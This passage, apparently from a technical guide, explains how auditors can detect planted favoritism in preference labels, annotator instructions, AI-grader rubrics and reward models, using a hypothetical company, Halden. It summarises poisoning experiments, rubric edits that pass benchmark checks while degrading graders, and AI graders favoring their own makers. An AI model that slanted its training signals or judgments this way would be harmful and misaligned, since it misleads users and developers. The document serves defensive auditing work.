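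They then checked the ranking by retraining, which gives much stronger evidence than a ranking alone. They tested the harmful compliance mentioned above, which appeared when a request came with a harmless formatting instruction such as a word limit. Removing the 30,000 top-ranked pairs cut the rate of harmful answers from 7.6% to 2.9%. Reversing their labels cut it to 1.7% but somewhat reduced math ability. Removing 30,000 random pairs left it at 6.7%. When they removed only 3,000 pairs, the gradient method and a language model that rated toxicity both did better than their ranking. Planted favoritism would probably involve hundreds or a few thousand pairs, so an auditor shouldn't choose the cheapest method based on the 30,000-pair result. The researchers haven't tested the method on RLHF with a separate reward model. They had the intermediate checkpoints and the full data because OLMo's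 developers publish them.

### What the tests can get wrong

Annotators may honestly prefer one principal, and the new annotators may honestly differ from the original ones. Movva and colleagues found that flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. If the new annotators come from another country or labeling firm, their disagreements with the original labels could be lopsided without any tampering. The control pairs in the relabeling sample test for this. If the labels for Halden's rivals show the same 200-to-100 imbalance, the new annotators probably have different tastes. If only Halden's labels show it, that explanation is much weaker.

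Differences in relevance can also look like favoritism. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasized sustainability won 34 points less often, though 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the center or on the left. On inspection, the answers seem to have lost because sustainability had little to do with the questions. Similarly, Halden could do better than a rival merely because its name came up in questions about cloud hosting while the rival's came up in questions about something else. The auditor should therefore compare principals on similar prompts.

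Favoritism is harder to detect when it works through proxies. A labeler could consistently prefer answers that recommend a certification only Halden holds, or that warn against a contract term only its rivals use. Searching for Halden's name would not find these pairs. A sorter that classifies pairs by whose interests they affect, rather than by the names they mention, may catch some of them, but only if the auditor tells it about the certification. Blind relabeling would still show the imbalance if the sample included those pairs, so part of the sample should come from pairs that name no candidate.

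Comparing one set of annotators with another can't reveal a bias they all share. If all of them live in the country whose government is the suspected principal, fresh annotators from the same country will agree with the recorded labels, and the disagreements will balance at 125 each. The auditor can recruit annotators from other countries, or show half of the annotators the same answers with a control's name in place of the principal's. Using a language model as the fresh annotator doesn't solve the problem, because it may have learned the same bias from its training data.

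Some poisoned data contains no wrong labels, as in Hahm and colleagues' experiment, and relabeling can't expose it. Relabeling might also have missed much of the poisoning by Baumgärtner and colleagues. Most of the pairs they added to the Reddit data contained a planted reply, closely modeled on one that people had liked, and a reply that people had rejected. New annotators would probably have chosen the planted reply too. To catch this kind of poisoning, an auditor has to check which pairs are in the data and who added them, as well as how annotators labeled them.

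## Testing annotator instructions and grading rubrics

Someone can make labels favor a principal by changing the instructions that annotators follow or the rubric that an AI grader applies, without editing the labels. Each label then accurately records what the annotator or grader decided, and new annotators who read the same instructions will mostly agree with it.

### Why agreement looks good

Labeling contractors commonly check quality by measuring agreement, or how often two annotators pick the same answer. In a set of 1,000 pairs about Halden, each with one answer that endorses it and one that doesn't, honest annotators choose the endorsement half the time, as before, and any two of them agree on 75% of the pairs. If someone reverses 100 labels in Halden's favor, a second annotator agrees with the recorded label on only 70%, so the tampering looks like a drop in quality.

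Now suppose that nobody changes the labels, but someone adds a sentence to the instructions telling annotators to prefer answers that commit to a proven provider such as Halden. If each annotator independently picks the answer endorsing Halden 90% of the time, two annotators agree on 82% of the pairs (0.9² + 0.1²), so label quality appears to have risen.

Cohen's kappa, a common statistic that corrects agreement for chance, can mislead in the same way:

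κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the contractor records each choice as "first answer" or "second answer", and the order is random, chance agreement is 50%. Kappa is 0.5 under the honest instructions and 0.64 under the biased ones. But if the auditor recodes each choice as "for Halden" or "against Halden", chance agreement under the biased instructions is 82% and kappa falls to zero, because the annotators agree only as often as their shared tendency to pick Halden would produce by chance. Kappa would also be near zero if Halden's answers were better in almost every pair, so this result justifies further investigation but does not establish favoritism.

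Quality control can strengthen the effect. Many contractors mix in test pairs with a known correct answer and drop annotators who miss too many. If the answer key follows the biased instructions, annotators who judge Halden fairly are dropped, and those who remain agree with each other even more.

### Judging the same pairs under a neutral instruction

To correct for this, the auditor recruits new annotators from one pool and randomly gives each of them either the original instruction or a neutral one. Former annotators are excluded because they may keep applying the old rule out of habit. Both groups judge the same pairs, including pairs about the control providers, through the same interface.

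Suppose the set has 400 pairs about Halden and 400 about its controls. The favorable answer wins 64% of the Halden pairs under the original instruction and 51% under the neutral one. For the controls, the figures are 52% and 51%. The two groups of annotators differed only by instruction and by chance, and chance would rarely produce a 13-point gap with this many pairs. The controls are needed because a new instruction, such as one that puts more weight on concrete advice, might raise the win rate of every provider's favorable answers.

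If the favorable answer also won 64% of the Halden pairs in the recorded labels, the written instruction is enough to explain the bias. If it won 75%, something else probably contributed, such as spoken guidance or later tampering.

No instruction is perfectly neutral. Telling annotators to reward "a clear recommendation" helps whichever company is best known, even if the author had no company in mind. It's therefore worth comparing the original instructions with two more neutral versions. The first removes only the suspicious sentence, to show what effect it had. The second is written by someone who hasn't seen the original and doesn't know which principal is under suspicion. It can expose a slant that runs through the whole document, which would remain after removing one sentence.

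### Reading every version

Comparing consecutive versions side by side shows every sentence added, deleted or reworded. For each change, the auditor records the date, author, approver and stated reason, then checks whether the reason fits the change. If the stated reason is "shortened for clarity" and the only deleted sentence was an instruction to penalize unsupported claims about cloud providers, someone should explain the choice.

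Identifying who wrote an instruction is a starting point, though blaming that person is sometimes convenient. In February 2025, Grok briefly blocked results with claims that Elon Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation, and xAI's chief engineer blamed a former OpenAI employee (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). That change affected the running chatbot, not its annotators, but an auditor of annotator instructions would also want to know who reviewed an edit and whether one person could make it alone.

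Worked examples deserve as much attention as the rules, because annotators under time pressure may copy the examples. A document can call for even-handedness and then show six sample comparisons in which the answer that recommends Halden always wins. The auditor can list every example, note which principals appear in it, and count how often the answer favoring each one wins. If each result were a coin flip, Halden would win all six about once in 64 tries. That is weak evidence of intent, but annotators who copy the examples may favor Halden whether or not anyone intended it.

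Much of what annotators learn isn't in the main document. Supervisors answer questions in chat channels, trainers explain borderline cases in video calls, and reviewers send work back with comments. The auditor should ask for the chat logs, training recordings, test pairs with their answer key, and every message that explained a rejection. Interviews can help fill the gaps. The interviewer can have an annotator judge a few pairs and explain the choices before asking about Halden, to avoid planting the idea.

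Searching for each candidate's name and aliases finds the clauses that single it out. As a simple check, the auditor can swap in a rival's name and ask whether the clause still makes sense. "Treat unconfirmed reports of Halden outages as misinformation" looks partial once the auditor notices that no other provider gets the same protection. Other clauses favor a candidate without naming it, either through a proxy, such as Halden's certification, or through asymmetry, such as requiring a source for criticism of "major providers" but not for praise.

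### Instructions that have become public

In 2025, Business Insider reported on xAI's instructions to its "AI tutors", the people who help train Grok. According to CBS News, the instructions told tutors to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". The onboarding documents also included rules that Grok shouldn't impose an opinion confirming or denying a user's bias, and should avoid claiming both sides of a debate have merit when they don't. These rules set a political slant but don't name a beneficiary. They match the public complaints of xAI's owner, Elon Musk, but an auditor looking for a principal would need something more specific, such as a clause about Musk or one of his companies.

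The public evidence doesn't settle how the tutors' instructions affected Grok. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) describes how The New York Times put questions from an ideology survey to successive versions of Grok. By July 11, xAI's updates had moved the answers to more than half the questions to the right, especially on government and the economy. But the answers to about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that tutors simply purged "woke" answers. An update can also include a new system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation, so the tests can't isolate the tutors' effect.

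xAI's tutors may no longer follow the instructions from 2025. In June 2026, the company replaced the head of its human data team, which includes hundreds of experts who train Grok, according to Bloomberg News' *Musk's xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026).

Apple's case comes closer to favoritism toward a principal. Politico compared 2024 and March 2025 versions of the annotation guidelines that Apple's subcontractor Transperfect used to evaluate Apple's AI. It reported changes on diversity programs, vaccines, elections and Trump, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes*. Most of these changes, like the xAI rules, concern political slant. But the newer guidelines also had a category called "Apple Brand Impacts", under which annotators were to treat prompts about Apple, its executives and its reputation as sensitive, according to Particle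 News' *Apple disputes report of AI guideline changes tied to Trump's return*.

That clause names the developer, and it would fail the name swap unless the guidelines protected other companies' executives too. But "sensitive" could mean that annotators should check claims about Apple with extra care, or that they should reward answers that avoid criticizing it. Only the accompanying examples, or labels on comparable pairs about Apple and its rivals, could distinguish these readings. Apple denied that its approach had changed and said its work follows its published Responsible AI principles. Transperfect also denied the allegations, and AppleInsider's *Apple's AI training guideline update twisted into political conspiracy* argued that Politico had misread an ordinary revision as political.

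The defense has some force. Transperfect pointed to more than 70 routine guideline updates in the past year, and anyone who picks two versions from such a long series can find changes that look meaningful. The auditor therefore needs every version. If the March 2025 changes were routine, the versions in between would probably show a gradual revision with reasons attached. Search Engine Roundtable's *Apple Intelligence Raters Guidelines Leaked* (2025) describes an earlier leak from the series, a document of about 170 pages called "Preference Ranking Guidelines". It was version 3.3, and versions 3.1 and 3.2 dated from September and November 2024.

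Some developers publish instructions voluntarily. OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper included extracts from its labeling instructions. Annotators had to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labeling training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. An auditor who read only the evaluation instructions would have got the priorities of the training labels backward. OpenAI has since published successive versions of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, so outsiders can compare them. Published principles like these help auditors judge whether a favoring rule was disclosed, but they aren't necessarily the text that annotators see.

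Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated an April 2024 draft of a Chinese state standard for annotation as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The draft covers several of the records an auditor would want. It requires annotation rules to include objectives, methods, quality indicators and examples. Reviewers check the work, arbitrators settle disputes between annotators, and both keep records. No one may hold two of these roles in the same task, and the annotation platform must log user activity in enough detail to trace changes to the data.

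The same draft favors one principal, the Chinese Communist Party. It defines safety to include preventing physical harm and disinformation and, as CSET notes, censoring content that criticizes Party rule or shows China in an unflattering light. Safety-related work should make up at least 30% of the annotation for fine-tuning data. Annotators must pass an assessment that covers their understanding of the rules, and they lose their qualification if they later fall short. High agreement among annotators selected this way would be little evidence that their labels were fair to the Party's critics.

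This partiality is overt, since the state published the standard. A developer could still keep its own, stricter annotation rules secret, or sell the model abroad without disclosing which rules shaped it. The final version, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology* (2025), took effect on November 1, 2025, but in late October CSET hadn't found a public copy of its full text. According to CSET's translation, China's broader safety standard for generative AI, which mainly targets services that can shape public opinion, refers readers to the annotation standard for annotation requirements. The draft requires the annotation organization to dispose of the data as its contract specifies when a task ends, so some of the evidence may be gone before auditors ask for it.

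In all these cases, an instruction changes a model only if the annotators received that version and followed it, the developer trained on their labels, and the labels changed the policy. Training records and interviews can help show whether annotators received the instruction, and judging the pairs under a neutral one can help show whether they followed it. The auditor then has to trace the labels into the reward model and the policy. CBS News similarly notes that nobody outside xAI knows whether the company used the replies to Musk's public appeal for "politically incorrect" but true facts to train Grok on.

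### Rubrics that pass their benchmark

An AI grader applies its rubric to every comparison, so a single edit to the rubric can affect hundreds of thousands of labels. Developers usually test an edited rubric on a benchmark of response pairs with trusted human labels, and accept the edit if the grader agrees with those labels as often as before. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang et al., 2026) tested whether a rubric could pass this check and still make the grader worse on other subjects.

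Their grader was Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba. They set up four pairs of data sets, each with a benchmark and a target domain. They used the benchmark to decide whether a rubric was acceptable, and they wanted the grader to go wrong on the target. For helpfulness, the benchmark was UltraFeedback, and the targets were real-world questions and creative writing from LMArena's user votes. For harmlessness, they combined PKU-SafeRLHF, RMB and HH-RLHF, three other collections of human judgments. The table gives the grader's agreement with the human labels under the original and the edited rubric.

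| Benchmark | Target | Agreement on benchmark | Agreement on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Real-world questions | 72.8% → 73.2% | 61.9% → 52.4% |
| UltraFeedback | Creative writing | 72.8% → 72.1% | 59.1% → 54.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | RMB | 68.6% → 70.6% | 82.6% → 54.7% |
| HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF | 67.4% → 69.1% | 69.8% → 62.7% |

Benchmark agreement barely changed, and in three cases it rose. On the targets, agreement fell by up to 9.5 percentage points for helpfulness and 27.9 for harmlessness, leaving the grader little better than chance in the worst case.

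Someone reading the edited rubrics might not have become suspicious. In blind comparisons, two language models consistently preferred them to the originals, and human readers favored them too. One edited rubric penalized extra context and unrequested explanation, which many editors would consider an improvement. Another told the grader to focus on the concrete risk of misuse and ignore ethical warnings. In one comparison, an assistant asked whether it cheats at games gave either a short denial or a denial with a reason. The human label and the original rubric favored the denial with a reason, while the edited rubric favored the short one. Each clause is defensible, and the harm comes from how much weight it gives one quality over another.

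The effect also carried over into trained models. Ding and colleagues had the grader label 20,000 pairs in each domain under each rubric, then trained policies on the labels with DPO. When trained and tested on the target domain, the policy from the edited rubric won only 40.2% of comparisons for real-world questions and 41.7% for harmlessness, as judged by another language model, where 50% would mean no difference. Policies trained and tested on the benchmark domain also did worse, winning 43.1% and 33.7%, even though the edited rubrics had passed the benchmark check. The judge, DeepSeek-V3, had also helped to write the edited rubrics, but separate reward models gave broadly similar results.

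The researchers then tried three standard safeguards: showing the grader a few correctly judged examples, taking a majority vote among three different graders, and requiring the rubric to pass a second benchmark. The table shows how many points of target agreement were still missing.

| Target | No safeguard | Examples | Vote of three graders | Second benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-world questions | 9.5 | 9.0 | 5.8 | 4.3 |
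| Creative writing | 4.6 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| RMB | 27.9 | 25.3 | 25.7 | 27.9 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 4.8 |

The vote helped little because all three graders read the same edited rubric and tended to make the same mistakes. The second benchmark was the best safeguard in three cases but did not help in the fourth, where agreement on it rose.

The edited rubrics in this experiment made the grader less accurate across a category of questions, but nobody tested whether an edit could make it favor a named company. Such favoritism would be easier to hide in the overall agreement score. If 1% of a benchmark of 1,000 pairs concerned Halden, a clause that flipped three of those ten judgments would change overall agreement by at most 0.3 points. It would be harder to hide in the rubric, because the clause would have to name Halden or rely on a trait that distinguishes it from its rivals,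 and a careful reader could look for either.

A drop in agreement on some domain is not a sign of bad intent either, because ordinary attempts to improve a rubric can do some of the same damage. Rubrics that the researchers tuned only for the benchmark also lost 4.7 points on PKU-SafeRLHF and 1.5 on real-world questions.

### Regrading a fixed set

To test a rubric change, the auditor can regrade one fixed set of answer pairs under the old rubric, the new rubric and an independently written one that serves as a neutral baseline. The auditor should choose the pairs before regrading and keep the grader, its settings and the order of the answers the same throughout. The results should then be compared separately for each principal, because an overall score can hide a shift toward one of them.

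In the following example, the set contains 200 pairs about Halden, 200 about its controls and 1,000 on other subjects with trusted human labels.

| | Old rubric | New rubric | Independent rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable answer wins, Halden | 104 of 200 (52%) | 136 of 200 (68%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Favorable answer wins, controls | 102 of 200 (51%) | 106 of 200 (53%) | 98 of 200 (49%) |
| Agreement with human labels, other subjects | 73% | 73% | 72% |

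The first row shows that the new rubric raised Halden's win rate by 16 points, compared with 2 points for the controls. The last row, which a developer would normally check, shows no sign of a problem.

To see whether chance could explain the increase, the auditor counts the pairs on which the grader's verdict changed. Suppose that 38 Halden pairs flipped toward the favorable answer and 6 flipped away from it, a net gain of 32. McNemar's test gives 32² / 44, or about 23, far above the 3.84 threshold. Among the controls, 17 pairs flipped toward the favorable answer and 13 away, for a statistic of about 0.5. As with rescored episodes, the auditor should also run the old rubric twice to measure the grader's noise.

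The independent rubric helps detect a bias that was present from the start. If the first version of the rubric already favored Halden, the old and new columns might both show 68%, and comparing versions would not reveal the bias. The independent rubric would still show about 50%. An auditor who suspects this should use two or three independent rubrics, for the same reason as with instructions.

To find the clause responsible, the auditor restores the old wording of each changed clause, one at a time, and regrades the Halden pairs. If restoring one clause cuts Halden's wins from 136 to 107, that clause accounts for most of the increase. Two clauses can have the same effect, for example if both reward the certification that only Halden holds. Restoring either one alone then changes little, so the auditor should also restore clauses in groups.

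When a rubric scores answers one at a time, the auditor compares average scores instead of wins. If one of a rubric's five criteria rewards recommending a provider with that certification, an answer that recommends Halden scores 0.2 higher than an otherwise equal answer. In the earlier calculation, a gap of that size raised a habit's frequency from 5% to 28% when the penalty for drift was low.

### Partiality in the grader itself

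A fair rubric can still produce biased labels if the grader favors someone. The most studied case is a language model that favors its own answers. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores of nine AI graders with expert human ratings on more than 5,000 answers. The human ratings were needed because a grader's own answers may deserve high scores. After allowing for quality, some graders, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, still gave their own answers significantly higher scores and also favored answers from other models in the same family.

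A model's favoritism toward its maker is distinct from favoritism toward its own writing, though both could benefit the same company. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) examined favoritism toward the maker more directly, with about 20,000 queries to four widely used models. In word-association tasks, the models overwhelmingly linked positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives rather than those of competitors. The preference also appeared when the models evaluated job candidates, security software proposals and medical chatbots.

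The preference vanished when the researchers queried the same models through an API, where the models often didn't recognize themselves. When the researchers told a model that it was a different model, it favored the identity they had assigned. Graders in training pipelines usually run through a similar interface, which is somewhat reassuring, but one line in the prompt telling the grader who it is could bring the preference back. The auditor should therefore run the grader with the exact prompt the developer used in training, then without any mention of its identity, and then with a rival's identity.

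Neither team trained a policy on the scores, and the models they tested are no longer the newest. The findings show that graders can have this kind of partiality, but not how much of it ends up in a finished model. The risk extends beyond word associations. Grok 4 consulted Musk's views before answering some political questions, and if xAI used such a model as a grader, its judgments on those subjects might lean toward his.

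To test whether a grader favors the company that made it, the auditor keeps the rubric fixed and changes the grader. Suppose graders from companies A and B judge the same pairs of answers, some about A's products and some about B's. A's grader picks the favorable answer in 62% of the pairs about A and 50% of those about B. B's grader picks it in 51% and 59%. If A's products were better, both graders would lean toward A. Instead, each leans toward its own maker, by 12 and 8 percentage points, which quality alone can't explain. Graders from two or three more companies would help show whether one of these two is the outlier.

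The list of principals that the labels might favor should include the grader's maker, even when a different company trained the policy. For example, GPT-4o picked the winners in the preference data for OLMo 2, which Ai2 developed. If GPT-4o had favored answers from OpenAI models, that preference would have entered the labels without anyone at OpenAI or Ai2 intending it.

A vote among graders from different companies helps more against this problem than against a slanted rubric, because the graders should favor different makers, so their biases partly cancel. But a vote won't help if the graders all learned the same opinion of a well-known company from the web, or if one model generated much of the training data for the others. It also won't help if all the makers have reason to please the same principal, such as a government that regulates them.

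A bias can come from the rubric, the grader or both, so the most informative design tests them together. With three rubrics and three graders, there are nine combinations. Each combination judges 400 pairs in both orders, because some graders favor whichever answer comes first. That makes 7,200 judgments, which cost very little compared with training. If Halden's advantage appears with every grader but only one rubric, the rubric is the likely source, whereas an advantage that appears with every rubric but only one grader probably comes from that grader.

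This only works if the auditor can still run the grader that produced the labels. If a company rents a grader, the provider may have since updated or withdrawn it, and a newer version may not have the same preferences. The developer should record the exact version and keep the grader's written judgments along with the labels. If the original is gone, the auditor can have other graders and human annotators judge the same pairs and check whether their judgments differ from the recorded labels mostly in one direction. That can reveal a bias in the labels, but it may not show whether the grader or its rubric caused it.

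## Testing the reward model

Biased labels affect the policy through the reward model trained on them, so an auditor who has that model's weights or can query it for scores can also test it directly. A data set may contain only 40 pairs about Halden, but the auditor can write any number of texts about Halden and score them with the reward model. The scores also combine the effects of reversed labels, slanted instructions and partial graders, so the auditor can look for a bias before knowing which of them caused it.

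### The name-swap test

The auditor scores texts that are identical except for the principal they concern. One round has six steps:

1. Write a prompt with a blank for the provider's name, such as "We run a small clinic. Should we move our records to ___?"
2. Write a favorable and an unfavorable answer with the same blank, matched in length, tone and quality. Neither should state a fact that is true of only some providers.
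3. Fill the blanks with Halden, then with each of five control providers. This gives 12 texts.
4. Score all 12 with the reward model.
5. For each provider, subtract the unfavorable answer's score from the favorable answer's. The result is that provider's gap.
6. Subtract the average gap of the five controls from Halden's gap. The result is Halden's excess gap.

The auditor repeats this with hundreds of templates that vary the topic, the user and the wording, then averages the excess gaps. If the reward model treats Halden like its controls, the average should be close to zero. In this hypothetical result, it isn't:

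| | Favorable answer | Unfavorable answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halden | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Best-known rival | 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Average of the other four controls | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.1 |

Comparing only the favorable answers would misleadingly suggest that the model favors the best-known rival, whose favorable answer scores 2.1 but whose unfavorable answer scores almost as high. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so a reward model can add any constant to both scores without changing the loss, and that constant can change when the name in the prompt changes. Subtracting one answer's score from the other's removes the constant.

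Halden's excess gap is 0.2. At β = 0.1, the formula for how training amplifies a gap gives a multiplier on the odds of a favorable answer that is about 7 times as large for Halden as for the controls (e² ≈ 7.4). If the starting model endorsed each provider 20% of the time, training would raise that to about 40% for a control and 83% for Halden.

Raw scores do matter when the prompt doesn't name a company. If a user asks which cloud provider a clinic should choose, an answer that endorses Halden competes directly with one that endorses a rival, and training pushes the policy toward whichever scores higher. The auditor should also run prompts like this and compare the endorsements' scores. The rivals used as controls need to be about as well known as Halden, because reward models tend to score common words higher.

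### How many templates

A reward model gives the same text nearly the same score every time, so the noise in this test comes from differences between templates. Halden may score unusually well on a question about backups and unusually badly on one about billing. Each template supplies one matched pair, made up of Halden's gap and the controls' average gap. The table assumes that the excess gap varies between templates with a standard deviation of 1, and it is calculated for a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real bias.

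| Excess gap | Multiplies the odds at β = 0.1 by | Pairs for one candidate | Pairs for each of 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 148 | 31 | 75 |
| 0.2 | 7 | 196 | 467 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 785 | 1,870 |
| 0.05 | 1.6 | 3,140 | 7,470 |

The last column applies the Bonferroni correction. Testing 100 candidates with 467 templates each, two answers per template and six names takes about 560,000 scores, which is little compute for anyone who can run the model. Writing good templates is harder. If the 467 templates are light paraphrases of ten sentences, they carry little more information than the ten. Cleaner templates reduce the number needed, which falls to a quarter if the standard deviation halves.

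A gap of 0.2 cannot be interpreted without knowing the scale of the scores, which differs enormously between models. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) swapped male and female pronouns in sentences about various occupations. The average absolute score difference was 0.002 in one reward model and 27 in another, mostly because the second uses a far wider scale. They therefore compared models by how often each version scored higher. An auditor of a single model can divide the gap by the β that the developer used with it, because how far the policy moves depends only on that ratio. If the developer rescaled the scores before training, the auditor must rescale them in the same way.

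If the developer used only DPO, the auditor can compute the scores from the policy and its starting model, as Ghazaryan and Dönmez did for 11 such policies. These scores are less reliable for answers that both models are very unlikely to write, because the ratio of two tiny probabilities can be huge. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* by weighting each ratio by the average of the two probabilities. To check the method, they trained a small model from Google's open Gemma family to favor ten words related to authority. The weighted measure recovered those words better than any alternative they tried.

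### What ordinary reward models already favor

Public reward models have strong biases that nobody is known to have planted, so an auditor needs to know how large these usually are before calling one suspicious. Ghazaryan and Dönmez's pronoun test is similar to a name swap, though it measures gender bias rather than favoritism toward a named principal. It uses 240 pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the pronoun is female or male. A neutral model would score the female version higher about half the time. Among five highly ranked reward models, the shares were roughly 27%, 47%, 51%, 60% and 65%. An auditor who treated any departure from 50% as evidence of tampering would have flagged at least three of the five models.

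An average can also hide a bias in these models. In another test, they scored a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical continuation of the same text. Skywork-8B, one of the five, scored the anti-stereotypical one higher about 49% of the time overall, which looks neutral. But the share was about 36% for gender, 42% for occupations, 57% for race and 60% for religion. Similarly, a reward model could favor Halden on security and penalize it on price. Halden's average excess gap could then be zero, but a policy trained on that reward model would still give slanted security advice. Halden's results should therefore be broken down by topic.

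The wording of the test matters as well. ArmoRM-8B, which picked the female version 51% of the time and looked the fairest of the five, had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes in the second test. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez added an explicit instruction to complete the sentence, between 9% and 32% of the verdicts in the pronoun test changed, and the share of female versions Skywork-8B picked rose from 27% to 39%. Since one family of templates is not enough, an auditor might write three families in different formats and take a bias seriously only if it has the same sign in all of them.

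For companies, countries and politicians, the best baseline comes from a study of language models. In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) created roughly 1,000 sentence templates for each task, such as judging a company's financial risk. Each template contained enough evidence to determine the correct label regardless of the name inserted. They filled the templates with the names of 984 politicians, 1,200 companies and the world's countries, and tested 16 open models in three languages, producing 1.9 billion data points. They standardized each result by subtracting the template's average over all names and dividing by the standard deviation.

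On this scale, Google scored +0.82, Microsoft +0.69 and Sweden +0.62, while Donald Trump scored −0.87 and North Korea −1.26. Left-of-center politicians averaged slightly above zero and right-wing ones slightly below. Scores also depended on the task. Israel scored above average on three tasks but well below average (−0.43) on judging breaches of international law. To check that invented sentences were a fair test, the researchers repeated the measurement on real news, tweets and fact-checks. For two versions of Llama 3 70B, scores on the invented and real text correlated at between 0.74 and 0.98.

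They didn't test reward models, but developers build reward models from language models like these and also use such models as AI graders. A reward model that scores praise of Google above praise of an obscure rival may therefore have learned to do so from the web. This is the main reason to choose controls that match the candidate in fame and reputation. Almost any model would seem to favor Google over the average company, but it might not favor Google over Microsoft.

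Reward models from different developers can also share a tilt. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven open reward models with the survey answers of 60 US demographic groups on 493 questions. How closely a model matched people overall depended mostly on the model, but the models largely agreed on which groups they matched better (average rank correlation 0.67). They came closest to people from the South and people with less formal education. Adding a description of a group to the prompt barely moved the scores toward that group's views, so a developer probably can't fix a tilt by telling the reward model to be fair. Elle collected most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, so newer models may differ. Still, if several unrelated public reward models show the same excess gap for Halden as the developer's model, a common cause is more likely than tampering by that developer.

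### Searching without a list of names

The name-swap test covers only the candidates on the auditor's list. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) searched more widely in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or word fragment, and each vocabulary contains about 128,000 or 256,000 of them. Sorting the tokens by score ranks the whole vocabulary from highest to lowest for each model.

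Two models from the same developer gave different lists. One put variants of "love" and "wonder" at the top, and the other put "freedom" first. At the bottom, the first had mostly slurs and words for violence, while the second had mostly fragments of computer code, along with "homosexuals". The researchers suggest that training against harmful content may explain the low score for "homosexuals", because words for minority groups often appear in the answers that annotators reject. If so, a company whose name appears mainly in rejected answers, for example because people ask the chatbot to defame it, could get low scores without anyone intending it.

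An auditor could ask instead which company a buyer should trust most and look for names near the top. Many names take more than one token, so it's more practical to score a long list of whole names. Christian and colleagues did something similar with more than 7,000 people, things and ideas from Wikipedia that the public had ranked on a voting website. The reward models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.29 with the public's and 0.55 with each other. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, one ranked "Sports bra" first, and another ranked the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* first.

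A reward model that nobody tampered with can rank a sports bra above everything else, so finding Halden at the top of one list is only a lead. The auditor should follow it up with a name-swap test on fresh templates. The scan is also biased toward famous names. Common words tended to get higher scores, and in several models they still did after the researchers adjusted for how positive each word was. The gap between the scores of a favorable and an unfavorable answer should be less sensitive to this, so the auditor can rank the names by that gap instead of by a one-word score.

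The one-word method can't show how a reward model would score a full paragraph. To find longer answers with high or low scores, the researchers used an algorithm that starts from a string of tokens and repeatedly swaps one token for another to raise or lower the score. The results were often ungrammatical, such as a string of compliments and emojis, but a company's name that kept appearing in them would be worth investigating.

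### Comparison with a reference model

If the developer's reward model has an excess gap for Halden, the labels may not be the cause. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, and Christian, Thompson and colleagues found that the reward model keeps some of the language model's values. Across 27 versions of the "greatest thing" question, reward models built on Meta's Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", relatively high, and those built on Gemma did the same for words about relationships, such as "friends". In another 27 versions that asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The underlying language models already differed in the same way before preference training.

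The researchers then trained their own reward models with the same data and settings, changing only the starting model. The difference between the Llama and Gemma versions narrowed early in training, but in a run on about 77,000 pairs it leveled off about a third of the way through without closing. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. A third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. Two public reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 pairs also differed greatly from each other, although their training method deliberately preserved part of the original language model.

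These experiments concern broad values, but a fondness for one company could presumably pass from a language model to a reward model in the same way. To separate this from the effect of the labels, the auditor can train reference models on trusted labels, meaning labels from fresh annotators who worked under neutral instructions. One reference starts from the same language model as the developer's reward model, and another starts from an unrelated one. All three then take the same name-swap test. These hypothetical results show how the pattern would point to a cause:

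| Developer's model | Reference, same starting model | Reference, different starting model | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.00 | The developer's labels or training |
| 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.01 | The starting model |
| 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.18 | Honest annotators prefer answers that favor Halden |

The figures are excess gaps, assuming the auditor has put all three models on the same scale. Real results will be messier, so the auditor should train each reference several times and check whether the developer's model falls outside the references' range.

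The trusted labels also have to include enough comparisons about Halden. With 400 of them, split about evenly, the fitted gap between favorable and neutral answers has a standard error of about 0.1, so the data would be compatible with a true gap anywhere from −0.2 to 0.2. A small general-purpose set would be worse, since the reference would mostly reflect its starting model. Results matching the second row also don't rule out deliberate bias. If the developer trained the starting model itself, someone could have planted the bias there, so the auditor would have to examine that model's training too.

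### Tracing a score to named features

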